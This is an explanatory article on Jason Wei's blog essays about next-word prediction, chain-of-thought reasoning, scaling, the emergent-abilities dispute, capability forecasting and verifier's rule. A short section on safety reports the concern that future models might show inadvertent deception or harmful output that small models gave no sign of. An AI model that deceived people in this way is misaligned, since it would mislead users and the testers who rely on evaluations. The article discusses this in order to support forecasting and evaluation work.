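# Jason Wei's blog: scaling, emergent abilities, verifiable tasks and how to do AI research

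## Who Jason Wei is and why he thinks large language models work

Jason Wei is an artificial intelligence researcher who has worked at Google, OpenAI and Meta. His best-known paper, from 2022, introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Wei keeps a blog on his personal website, with about a dozen short essays on how such models behave and how to do research. He writes informally, in the first person, and often argues from small examples.

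Wei's earliest essays, from late 2022 and early 2023, are *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, *Research I enjoy* and *Practicing AI research*. In 2023 he added *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* and an account of tracking his Twitter followers in a spreadsheet. His essay on why language models work followed in 2023 or 2024, and *Successful language model evals* in 2024. Four essays date from 2025: *Dopamine cycles in AI research*, *AI research is a max-performance domain*, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule* and *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. A separate page, *Thoughts*, lists 76 shorter posts from 2022 to 2025, including "Manually inspect data" and "Yolo runs".

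Wei was a research scientist at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023. He says his work there popularized chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning (training a model on tasks phrased as instructions) and the study of emergent abilities (those that large models have and small ones lack). He moved to OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and on deep research, a system that searches the web to answer hard questions. In July 2025 he left for Meta's new superintelligence lab, according to the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心, 2026) in *Jason Wei, father of chain of thought, leaves Meta*. On 17 November 2026, the start-up Mercor announced that he was joining as chief scientist.

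Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment company. It now supplies AI developers with human experts, training data and evaluations, and a funding round in November 2026 valued it at $20 billion. *Meta TBD Lab researcher Jason Wei moves to Mercor*, in the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞), reported that Wei, commenting on the move, said data will shape where the field goes next as more companies start to train models. He may well be right, but he made the remark as the incoming chief scientist of a company that sells data, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that Wei had been a customer before that. Wei wrote the essays on his blog before he took the job. In the one result Mercor has published that bears on his claim about data, further training raised an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 16% to 27% on APEX-Agents, but Synced notes that this benchmark is Mercor's own.

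### Predicting the next word

In *Some intuitions about large language models*, which he also titles *Six intuitions*, Wei treats it as an open question why these models work so well, given that developers first train them only to predict the next word. He offers six informal answers, many of which came from reading data by hand. The first four are about the basic mechanism, and the last two are about what changes when models get large.

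To predict the next word, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Wei (2024) illustrates this in his conference slides, *Intuitions on language models*, with an unfinished sentence about what Dartmouth students like to do on weekends and a list of candidates from "aardvark" to "zucchini" that includes "drink" and "study". Training compares these probabilities with the word that really came next. If the model gave that word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows quickly as *p* shrinks. The average penalty over a large body of text is the loss, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss.

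Wei's first intuition is that this one exercise contains a great many others. To predict well on varied text, a model has to pick up whatever knowledge or skill would have helped with each particular word. His examples pair a likely continuation with an unlikely one:

| What the prediction takes | Text so far | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | In my free time, I like to | run | banana |
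| Word meaning | I went to the zoo to see giraffes, lions, and | zebras | spoon |
| World knowledge | The capital of Denmark is | Copenhagen | London |
| Judging sentiment | I was laughing the entire time, the movie was | good | bad |
| Translation | The word for "pretty" in Spanish is | bonita | hola |
| Arithmetic | First grade arithmetic exam: 3 + 8 + 4 = | 15 | 11 |

Wei admits that these tasks are idealized and that real text involves odder ones. He goes token by token through a sentence saying that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Predicting "2017" takes factual recall, predicting the comma after it is a small task of its own, and predicting "that" takes grammar. For the next word, "relies", Wei writes "impossible task?", since nothing in the text so far singles out that verb. Some of the loss will therefore remain however good the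 model gets.

The intuition explains why a model learns many skills better than it explains how well the model learns each one. Wei says that prediction "forces" a model to learn these things, but the pressure to learn any one skill depends on how often the text requires it, and a wrong sum adds to the loss on only one token among billions. A model can lower its loss for a long time by improving at grammar and facts while it stays bad at arithmetic. Wei lists syntax, semantics and factual knowledge as things the model learns, but he qualifies reasoning with "perhaps even".

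The second intuition is about how people use a model once they have trained it. Machine learning traditionally meant collecting pairs of inputs and outputs, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", and adjusting a model until it mapped one onto the other. Next-word prediction can absorb this. A user writes a few pairs into the prompt and ends with a new input, and the likeliest continuation is then the matching output. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting. The parameters stay as they were, so whatever the model picks up, it picks up from the text in front of it. Wei credits OpenAI's GPT-3 paper with pioneering the method and with showing that more examples in the prompt improve the results. (His sixth intuition takes up the doubt whether models learn the mapping itself from such examples or merely the format.)

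He also says there is no deep reason to stick to input-output pairs. The format is a habit from older machine learning, and people also teach each other with instructions and explanations. Chain-of-thought prompting applies this idea by putting an explanation between the input and the output.

### Giving a model room to work

The third intuition is about why an explanation should help, and it starts from the observation that tokens differ in how much information they carry. After "a researcher at OpenAI working on large language", the word "models" is nearly certain, and leaving it out would lose little. After "Jason Wei's favorite color is", almost any color is possible. In information theory, a word with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with probability 0.99 carries about 0.01 bits, while one of eight equally likely colors carries 3.

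Wei's other example is a token that is hard to compute. His question asks for the square of ((8-2)*3+4)^3/8 and offers three answers: (A) 1,483,492, (B) 1,395,394 and (C) 1,771,561. The prompt stops just where the letter should come. Worked by hand, the problem goes like this:

- 8 − 2 = 6
- 6 × 3 = 18
- 18 + 4 = 22
- 22³ = 10,648
- 10,648 ÷ 8 = 1,331
- 1,331² = 1,771,561, so the answer is C

Each line needs the result of the line before. A model that must give the letter immediately has to work through all six lines in the computation for a single token. The size of the network fixes the amount of that computation, however hard the question is. If the chain is too long, the model can only guess, and will be right about one time in three. A model that can write first can spend one or more tokens on each line. Once it has written "22", it can read that back and only has to predict the cube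 of 22 next. After it reaches 1,331, it can even use a shortcut, because the square of a number ending in 1 also ends in 1, and only C does. A model that hasn't reached 1,331 can't use this shortcut.

To a weak predictor, the color and the letter are both guesses among several options. But the question already determines the letter, so more computation can remove the uncertainty about it, while it can't reveal Wei's favorite color. This is what Wei means when he advises giving language models "time to think".

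### From prompting to o1

The experiments behind this advice predate the essay. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used existing models without changing them. For most of their mathematics tests, they wrote one set of eight sample problems by hand, each with a short worked solution, and put the set in the prompt before the new question. They compared this with the ordinary few-shot format, in which each sample question comes with only its answer. They tested five families of models, and the largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

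On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics word problems, the worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. PaLM set a new record, beating a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had trained specially for such problems and combined with a verifier, a second model that judged the proposed solutions. On single-step problems the gain was tiny or negative, as one would expect if the benefit comes from splitting up long calculations. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

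The team also read the output, much as Wei later advised. Of 50 correct answers from Google's LaMDA model, 48 had sound reasoning and two were correct by chance. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had reasoning that was almost right, with a calculation slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

A control experiment by Wei and colleagues complicates the third intuition as he later phrased it. The essay describes chain of thought as a way to give a model more computation per answer. To test that idea alone, they had models print a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem. The models scored about the same with these contentless extra tokens as without them. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, which is evidence against the theory that the worked examples merely remind a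 model of relevant knowledge. Extra computation seems to help when the model can store intermediate results in words and numbers and build on them. The test is not strict, since a row of dots as long as an equation is much shorter than a full written solution, and the models had not been trained to use dots. Still, the results fit this explanation better than the idea that models just need more time.

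Prompting is limited because the models of 2022 had learned from text that people wrote, and a worked example in the prompt led them to continue in the same manner. Most written solutions leave out the wrong turns people took while finding them, so a model that imitates them gets little practice in noticing a mistake and starting again. The difference between "CoT before and after o1", the title of a short post Wei wrote in 2024, is how the model acquires its reasoning.

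OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) to train o1 to produce chains of thought. In RL, a model attempts a problem many times and each attempt receives a reward, for instance for a correct final answer. Training then makes the tokens of well-rewarded attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply the reasoning, because training reinforces chains that lead to right answers whether or not they resemble textbook solutions.

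In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei explains why he prefers reinforcement learning (RL) to imitation. Imitation is useful at the start, because a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward to learn from. After that, he argues, imitation limits the model, because its strengths differ from those of the people it copies, and it does better to learn from its own attempts. Researchers call this "on-policy" training. Wei says it is well accepted that RL beats training on human-written chains of thought for math word problems, but he gives no figures, and most of the essay is about applying the lesson to his own life. RL also requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, which Wei had already discussed in his essay on verification.

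His lecture slides, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, describe two paradigms, first scaling up next-word prediction and then scaling up RL on chains of thought. Measurements since o1 are consistent with the second paradigm having added something. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Companies also made many other changes in those years, so the gap cannot all be attributed to RL.

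### Falling loss, and how much of it is due to scale

In the same slides Wei calls scaling "the engine of progress in AI". By scaling he means training larger networks on more data, which takes more computation. His fourth intuition is that scaling will keep improving the loss. He cites work on scaling laws, which found that loss on new text falls smoothly as computation grows. Researchers usually fit a curve of the form L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is the computation, E is the loss that no model can remove (the "relies" in Wei's example), and A and α are fitted to the data. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. The curve is regular enough to be useful for planning. Wei notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss from the results of smaller models, using up to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4 took.

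Why scaling works is less clear, and he calls his two suggestions "hand-wavy". The first is that large models can memorize more facts. The second is that a small model, with little capacity, may be limited to simple correlations, such as which words tend to occur together, while a large one can learn more complex rules.

Outsiders had little data to check the forecast against until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The log-perplexity, another name for the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47% between the first figure and the last. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration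 in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that progress has not levelled off in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only predicts text. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures do not show how fast prediction improved on other kinds of writing. Even so, Wei's forecast that the loss would keep improving has held up well.

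OpenAI's curve doesn't establish that scale is the reason, because it plots loss against the date, and over four years developers changed their methods as well as their budgets. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper *Scaling laws for neural language models*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of using a given amount of computation, has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high, so anyone who attributed the recent gains to the size of the training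 runs was probably relying on inflated numbers.

This counts against the broader statement in Wei's essay that scaling is "the key reason" next-word prediction works as well as it does, at least as an account of the last few years. It does not refute the scaling laws, which describe what happens when a developer enlarges a model and keeps the recipe fixed. Some of the progress also never appears in the loss. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Wei's own best-known contributions, chain-of-thought prompting and the work on o1, are changes of method that made models far more capable without making them better at predicting text.

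Other estimates agree with Kaplan's, though less firmly. A 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. Any such split is rough, because many new methods work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one with 100,000 times the computation 4 times as efficient, so a company that had stayed small would hardly have noticed the improvement. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

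## Emergent abilities: do new skills appear suddenly as models grow?

A model's loss may fall smoothly as training grows, but scores on the tasks people care about, such as adding numbers or answering questions about law, sometimes stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" is about changes of quantity that lead to changes of kind.

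On a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected its architecture or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

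In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei draws four conclusions from such cases. Nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Trainers don't specify these abilities, because the training objective is only to predict the next word. Nobody has tested every possible task, so the full range of abilities is unknown. Further scaling should bring out more emergent abilities.

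These claims differ in strength. The second is true of nearly everything a language model learns, including skills that improve gradually, so it doesn't distinguish emergent abilities. The last is an extrapolation, and Wei and colleagues were more careful about it in the 2022 paper, writing that some abilities may never emerge and others may level off too low to be useful. They also warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better data. This fits the later evidence that better methods have driven much of the progress. Critics have mostly disputed the first claim, about prediction.

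### A smooth total can hide a jump

Wei's fifth intuition about language models explains how a skill could appear suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. The overall loss is a weighted average of the losses on a huge number of small tasks, and the tasks need not improve together. A model whose loss falls from 4 to 3 may already have had perfect grammar and improved mostly in mathematics.

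Suppose, for illustration, that arithmetic makes up 0.1% of the tokens in a text, and that four models of increasing size have these losses:

| Model | Loss on other text | Loss on arithmetic | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 0.50 | 2.78 |

Between the third model and the fourth, the typical probability of the correct arithmetic token rises from about 2% to about 61%. This barely affects the total loss, which would still round to 2.78 for the fourth model if the arithmetic loss had stayed at 4.00.

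The example shows that a jump is possible. Wei's evidence that jumps happen comes from about 200 tasks, on which some scores rose smoothly, some stayed flat and some shot up. In the example, the arithmetic loss itself drops suddenly. But a score can also jump while the loss on that task falls smoothly, and most of the later dispute is about this possibility.

Wei's sixth intuition is that only large models can learn a new rule from the examples in a prompt. More examples improve a model's answers, but perhaps only by showing it the format. One group of researchers gave GPT-3 examples with random labels, and it did barely worse, which suggested that it was not learning the rule.

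Wei points to a harder test in which the labels in the examples are reversed, so that every positive film review is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model that follows the examples should give the "wrong" answer. The largest models, including PaLM with 540 billion parameters, did so, and their scores against the true labels fell. Small models answered as before. Reversed labels give better evidence than random ones because they contradict what the model learned in training. Wei concludes that models use the mapping in the examples only if they are large enough. That may be too strong, since a small model could detect the mapping and still give more weight to what it learned in training.

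### The list of 137

To show how common emergence is, Wei compiled a list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, giving the model at which each ability appeared.

| Where the entries come from | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors | 67 | Modified arithmetic (GPT-3, 13 billion parameters); causal judgment (PaLM, 540 billion) |
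| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 51 | Anatomy (Chinchilla, 7 billion); international law (Chinchilla, 70 billion) |
| Individual papers | 7 | Toxicity classification (Gopher, 7.1 billion); Word in Context (PaLM, 540 billion) |
| Prompting strategies | 12 | Writing out the steps of a computation (LaMDA, 40 million); chain of thought (LaMDA, 68 billion) |

A prompting strategy counts as emergent if it helps only models above a certain size. The list shows that the pattern is widespread, but the total of 137 overstates the number of separate discoveries. The 51 MMLU entries are subjects within a single exam, and four of the twelve strategies are chain of thought or variants of it. Wei also assigns every MMLU entry to a Chinchilla model with either 7 or 70 billion parameters. Because the list includes no sizes in between, it can't show whether those scores jumped or rose steadily.

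Wei has said that the 2022 paper "has no experiments". It mostly gathers other people's results, so its argument depends on how those people measured success.

### Does the scoring method create the jump?

The best-known objection, from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), is that a model can improve gradually while a strict score makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if all five digits are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

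| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 80% to 99% adds 19 points per digit but 62 points of exact match. At the bottom of the range, exact match hides progress. A model that improves from 10% to 30% per digit has learned a good deal but still gets only about one sum in 400 entirely right. Small tests make such progress even harder to see. On 20 questions, a model with a true score of 3% will get zero about half the time, and a reader of the chart will think it can't add at all.

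Multiple-choice scores have a similar effect. Suppose a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 49%, then 51%, then 55%. The model picks the option with the higher probability, so its score on that question jumps from 0 to 1 between 49% and 51%, even though the probability rose gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in several ways. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs with two metrics. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, improved smoothly. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

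They then looked at published BIG-Bench results and found signs of emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. In Wei's annotations, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. For LaMDA, they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which is based on the probability the model gives to each option, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image networks by inventing strict scores, such as one that gave credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

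The arithmetic tests are the most convincing evidence, because the outputs stay the same and only the scoring changes. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores anyway, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

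Wei replies that strict scores are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help anyone judge whether the model can add. This is a good defense of exact match, but it doesn't address the claim that the underlying improvement was gradual. Wei had already accepted part of that claim in the 2022 paper, where he and his colleagues noted that exact match could make steady improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance.

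His better reply is that changing the score does not always remove the jump. On a BIG-Bench task that asks the model to transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink, and Wei says scores that award partial credit still rise sharply at the same threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) also found emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used the probability of the correct answer as the score.

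Wei also cites U-shaped curves, on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. He doubts that a different metric would make these curves smooth, but that is a guess until someone rescores the same outputs. The curves do rule out simple extrapolation, because the trend in the smaller models points the wrong way. Overall, the choice of metric explains many of the jumps on Wei's list, probably including his arithmetic examples, but not all of them.

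### The logarithmic axis and the gaps between models

Another objection is that the charts can make steady improvement look sudden. Emergence plots usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the size of the model. Suppose a score rises by one point for every 10 billion parameters, so that it is 1 at 10 billion, 10 at 100 billion and 100 at a trillion. The score forms a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it looks flat at first and then rises steeply.

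A logarithmic axis can mislead, but Wei shows that it doesn't explain the spike in his main example. When he redrew the arithmetic chart on an ordinary axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. He also rightly defends the logarithmic axis as the natural choice, because developers increase model size by multiples (the PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) and usually want to know what the next multiple will bring.

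The last objection in the essay is that the charts include too few models. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to score 50% and one with 1,000,001 to score 90%, so with enough sizes in between, any curve should look continuous. Wei grants this in theory, but says the score would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. He contrasts GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI could predict from far smaller models, with abilities that remain unpredictable even from models with half the computation.

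This reply weakens Wei's claim. If the curve may be smooth at finer intervals of model size, then "sudden" only means fast compared with the gaps between the models people train. Those gaps can be large. Two of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. Wei can still claim that the rise is hard to predict, which is the more important part of his argument.

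### Sharp, predictable and useful

People on both sides of this dispute tend not to separate three questions: whether performance rises sharply as models grow, whether anyone could have predicted the rise, and whether it matters to users. Claims about emergence reached journalists and members of Congress, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that confusion about the term often hampered the discussion.

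How sharp a curve looks depends on the score, but whether the rise matters depends on the task. A model that gets 59% of sums right is useless as a calculator, so a rise to 95% matters to users even if accuracy per digit improves gradually. Whether forecasters can predict the rise depends on what they can measure in small models. They can sometimes know where a sharp rise will come, but even a smooth measure helps them little unless they know how it relates to the score that matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper does not explain which scores will improve abruptly or when, and "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

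In 2023, Wei left open whether researchers could predict a large model's loss on a task from small models and then convert that loss into an exact-match score. He had seen no substantial evidence that this would work, but said it would be very significant if it did.

### Forecasting what small models cannot do

Meta tried nearly this procedure a year later, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Its researchers used small models to relate training computation to the probability of the correct answer on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to accuracy. The forecast for their largest model, which used about 3,800 times as much computation as the largest of the small ones, was only slightly too low. However, they also used Meta's earlier Llama 2 models to fit the S-shaped curve, and some of those had far more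 training than the small ones. When an ability is new, a forecaster has no models further along the curve to use.

Snell and colleagues took on the harder problem of predicting emergence using only models that score near chance. They finetuned partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, meaning they trained each version further on the task. With more finetuning data, scores began to rise in weaker models. They measured how this starting point moved with the amount of data, then extended the trend back to the few examples that fit in a prompt. They used larger models, which they had left out of the prediction, to find where the rise actually began.

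The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks tested, but only over a short range. On MMLU they worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation, and on CommonsenseQA only up to 1.9 times as much. A developer whose next model is ten times larger would get no warning of new skills.

Forecasting is easier for skills that small models already have to some degree. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from computation, without using the loss. Their formula is −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), *C* is computation, and *A* and α are fitted for each benchmark. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the computation of those used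 to fit the formula. But they left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, the range where Wei's problem arises.

The choice of smooth measure also makes a large difference. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps. The rankings of 18 reasoning models by these measures had a correlation of 0.81 with their actual test results, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. The measures also roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy over an 18-fold range of computation.

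General loss is more informative when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models trained on the same data and with equal loss have equal abilities, even if nobody can predict those abilities. They also report that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably in earlier work, and that choosing the score carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. This supports Schaeffer and Wei about equally.

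The strongest result so far comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026). Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto worked on both this paper and the 2022 emergence paper. The researchers made a benchmark gradually easier by showing the model part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Small models that score near zero without help then score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow.

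A bigger hint turned out to act much like a bigger model. In its simplest form, the rule they fitted is

accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

where *C* is the logarithm of training computation, *H* is the size of the hint, the β terms are fitted numbers and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. (The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.) Small models with hints fill in the upper part of the curve, and setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for a large model without hints.

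On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same small models was off by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

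This largely answers Wei's question. The forecast covered a thousandfold increase in computation, started from models that mostly fail, and predicted the strict score itself. However, only one of the five model families was a true series trained on a single recipe, and the method that gave the 3-point error needs a stronger "teacher" model. The forecasts were also sensitive to chance variation in training. With a single training run for most sizes, that method's average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

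### Why prediction matters for safety

Wei ends his 2023 essay by saying he is especially keen on work that predicts emergence, because emergence "includes risks as well as abilities". In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and producing harmful content as behaviors that might appear only in future models. If a small model scores zero on a test for a dangerous skill, its developer may wrongly conclude that the next model will be safe too.

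The mirage argument doesn't remove this worry. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that manages each step half the time completes the attack about once in a thousand attempts, while one that manages each step 90% of the time completes it about once in three. Victims would see a sudden change even though the success rate per step may have improved smoothly. Scoring the individual steps as well as the whole attack lets testers see progress before a model first completes the attack.

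Hints could serve the same purpose. For instance, a tester could start a model partway through a successful attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this kind of test for tasks with many steps, but they have not tried hints on safety evaluations. Their method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions, so it can only forecast dangers that somebody has already thought to test for.

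## Verifier's rule: does AI master whatever can be checked?

Wei's work on emergence was about what larger models would be able to do. In a July 2025 essay he looks at the tasks instead, and argues that AI will become good at whatever people can easily check.

The essay begins with what Wei calls asymmetry of verification, the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Engineers spent years building Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site is working. Other tasks have little or no gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Sometimes checking is harder than proposing a solution. Anyone can suggest a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

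Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a grader can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance. With good test cases, a computer can check a program without anyone reading the code. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, but can then reuse them to check any number of attempts. Sometimes preparation helps with only some answers. A list of famous Dutch soccer players helps check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on it.

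### The rule and the argument for it

Verifier's rule holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls the relationship "proportional" and adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** a check takes a few seconds.
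- **Scalable to verify:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

His argument has three steps. The history of deep learning suggests that developers can optimize virtually anything they can measure. Anyone who can verify solutions can also build an RL environment, a set of tasks with a way to reward attempts, because the result of the check can serve as the reward. And when checks are fast and reliable, a network can go through many rounds of adjustment and learn a lot from each.

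Developers were already training models on problems with checkable answers when the essay came out. OpenAI had released o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek R1, and both models had learned to reason partly from such problems. Wei contributed a name for the practice and a list of conditions. Researchers now cite him for the idea, and LimX Dynamics, a Chinese robotics company, has republished the essay with a commentary recommending that vague goals be turned into measurable ones.

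Wei called his claim a "law" in the earlier version of the essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. In the later version, he calls it a rule and adds a comparison with P = NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Wei says the rule is not about how long AI will need. The rule also applies to physical tasks, such as finding a better catalyst or a more aerodynamic car, if someone can measure the results quickly and at scale.

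His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the basis for new proposals. One suitable problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can check whether an arrangement fits and rank arrangements by size, so the problem has all five properties. The goal is to find one good solution to an unsolved problem, so it doesn't matter if the system does well only on the problems it practised on, which is normally a concern in machine learning. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years.

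But AlphaEvolve is better evidence for the value of guessing and checking than for a rule about training, because its language models are already trained before the search begins.

### How much easier is checking?

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured the gap for questions that require web search. They gave three open models a search tool and counted how often each used it to find an answer and how often to check one. BrowseComp has questions about hard-to-find facts, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and GAIA is a set of mostly easier tasks for AI assistants.

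| Benchmark | GLM-4.5 (solve / check) | K2 (solve / check) | Qwen3-2507 (solve / check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

Checking took fewer searches in every case, but for K2 on GAIA the difference was tiny.

The team then tested whether the gap was useful on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. When GLM-4.5 tried each question eight times and gave its most common answer, it was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised the score to 40.8% but took about 560 more tool calls. When the team instead had the model check the answers it already had, and weighted the votes by its confidence in each, the score rose to 45% with only about 100 more calls.

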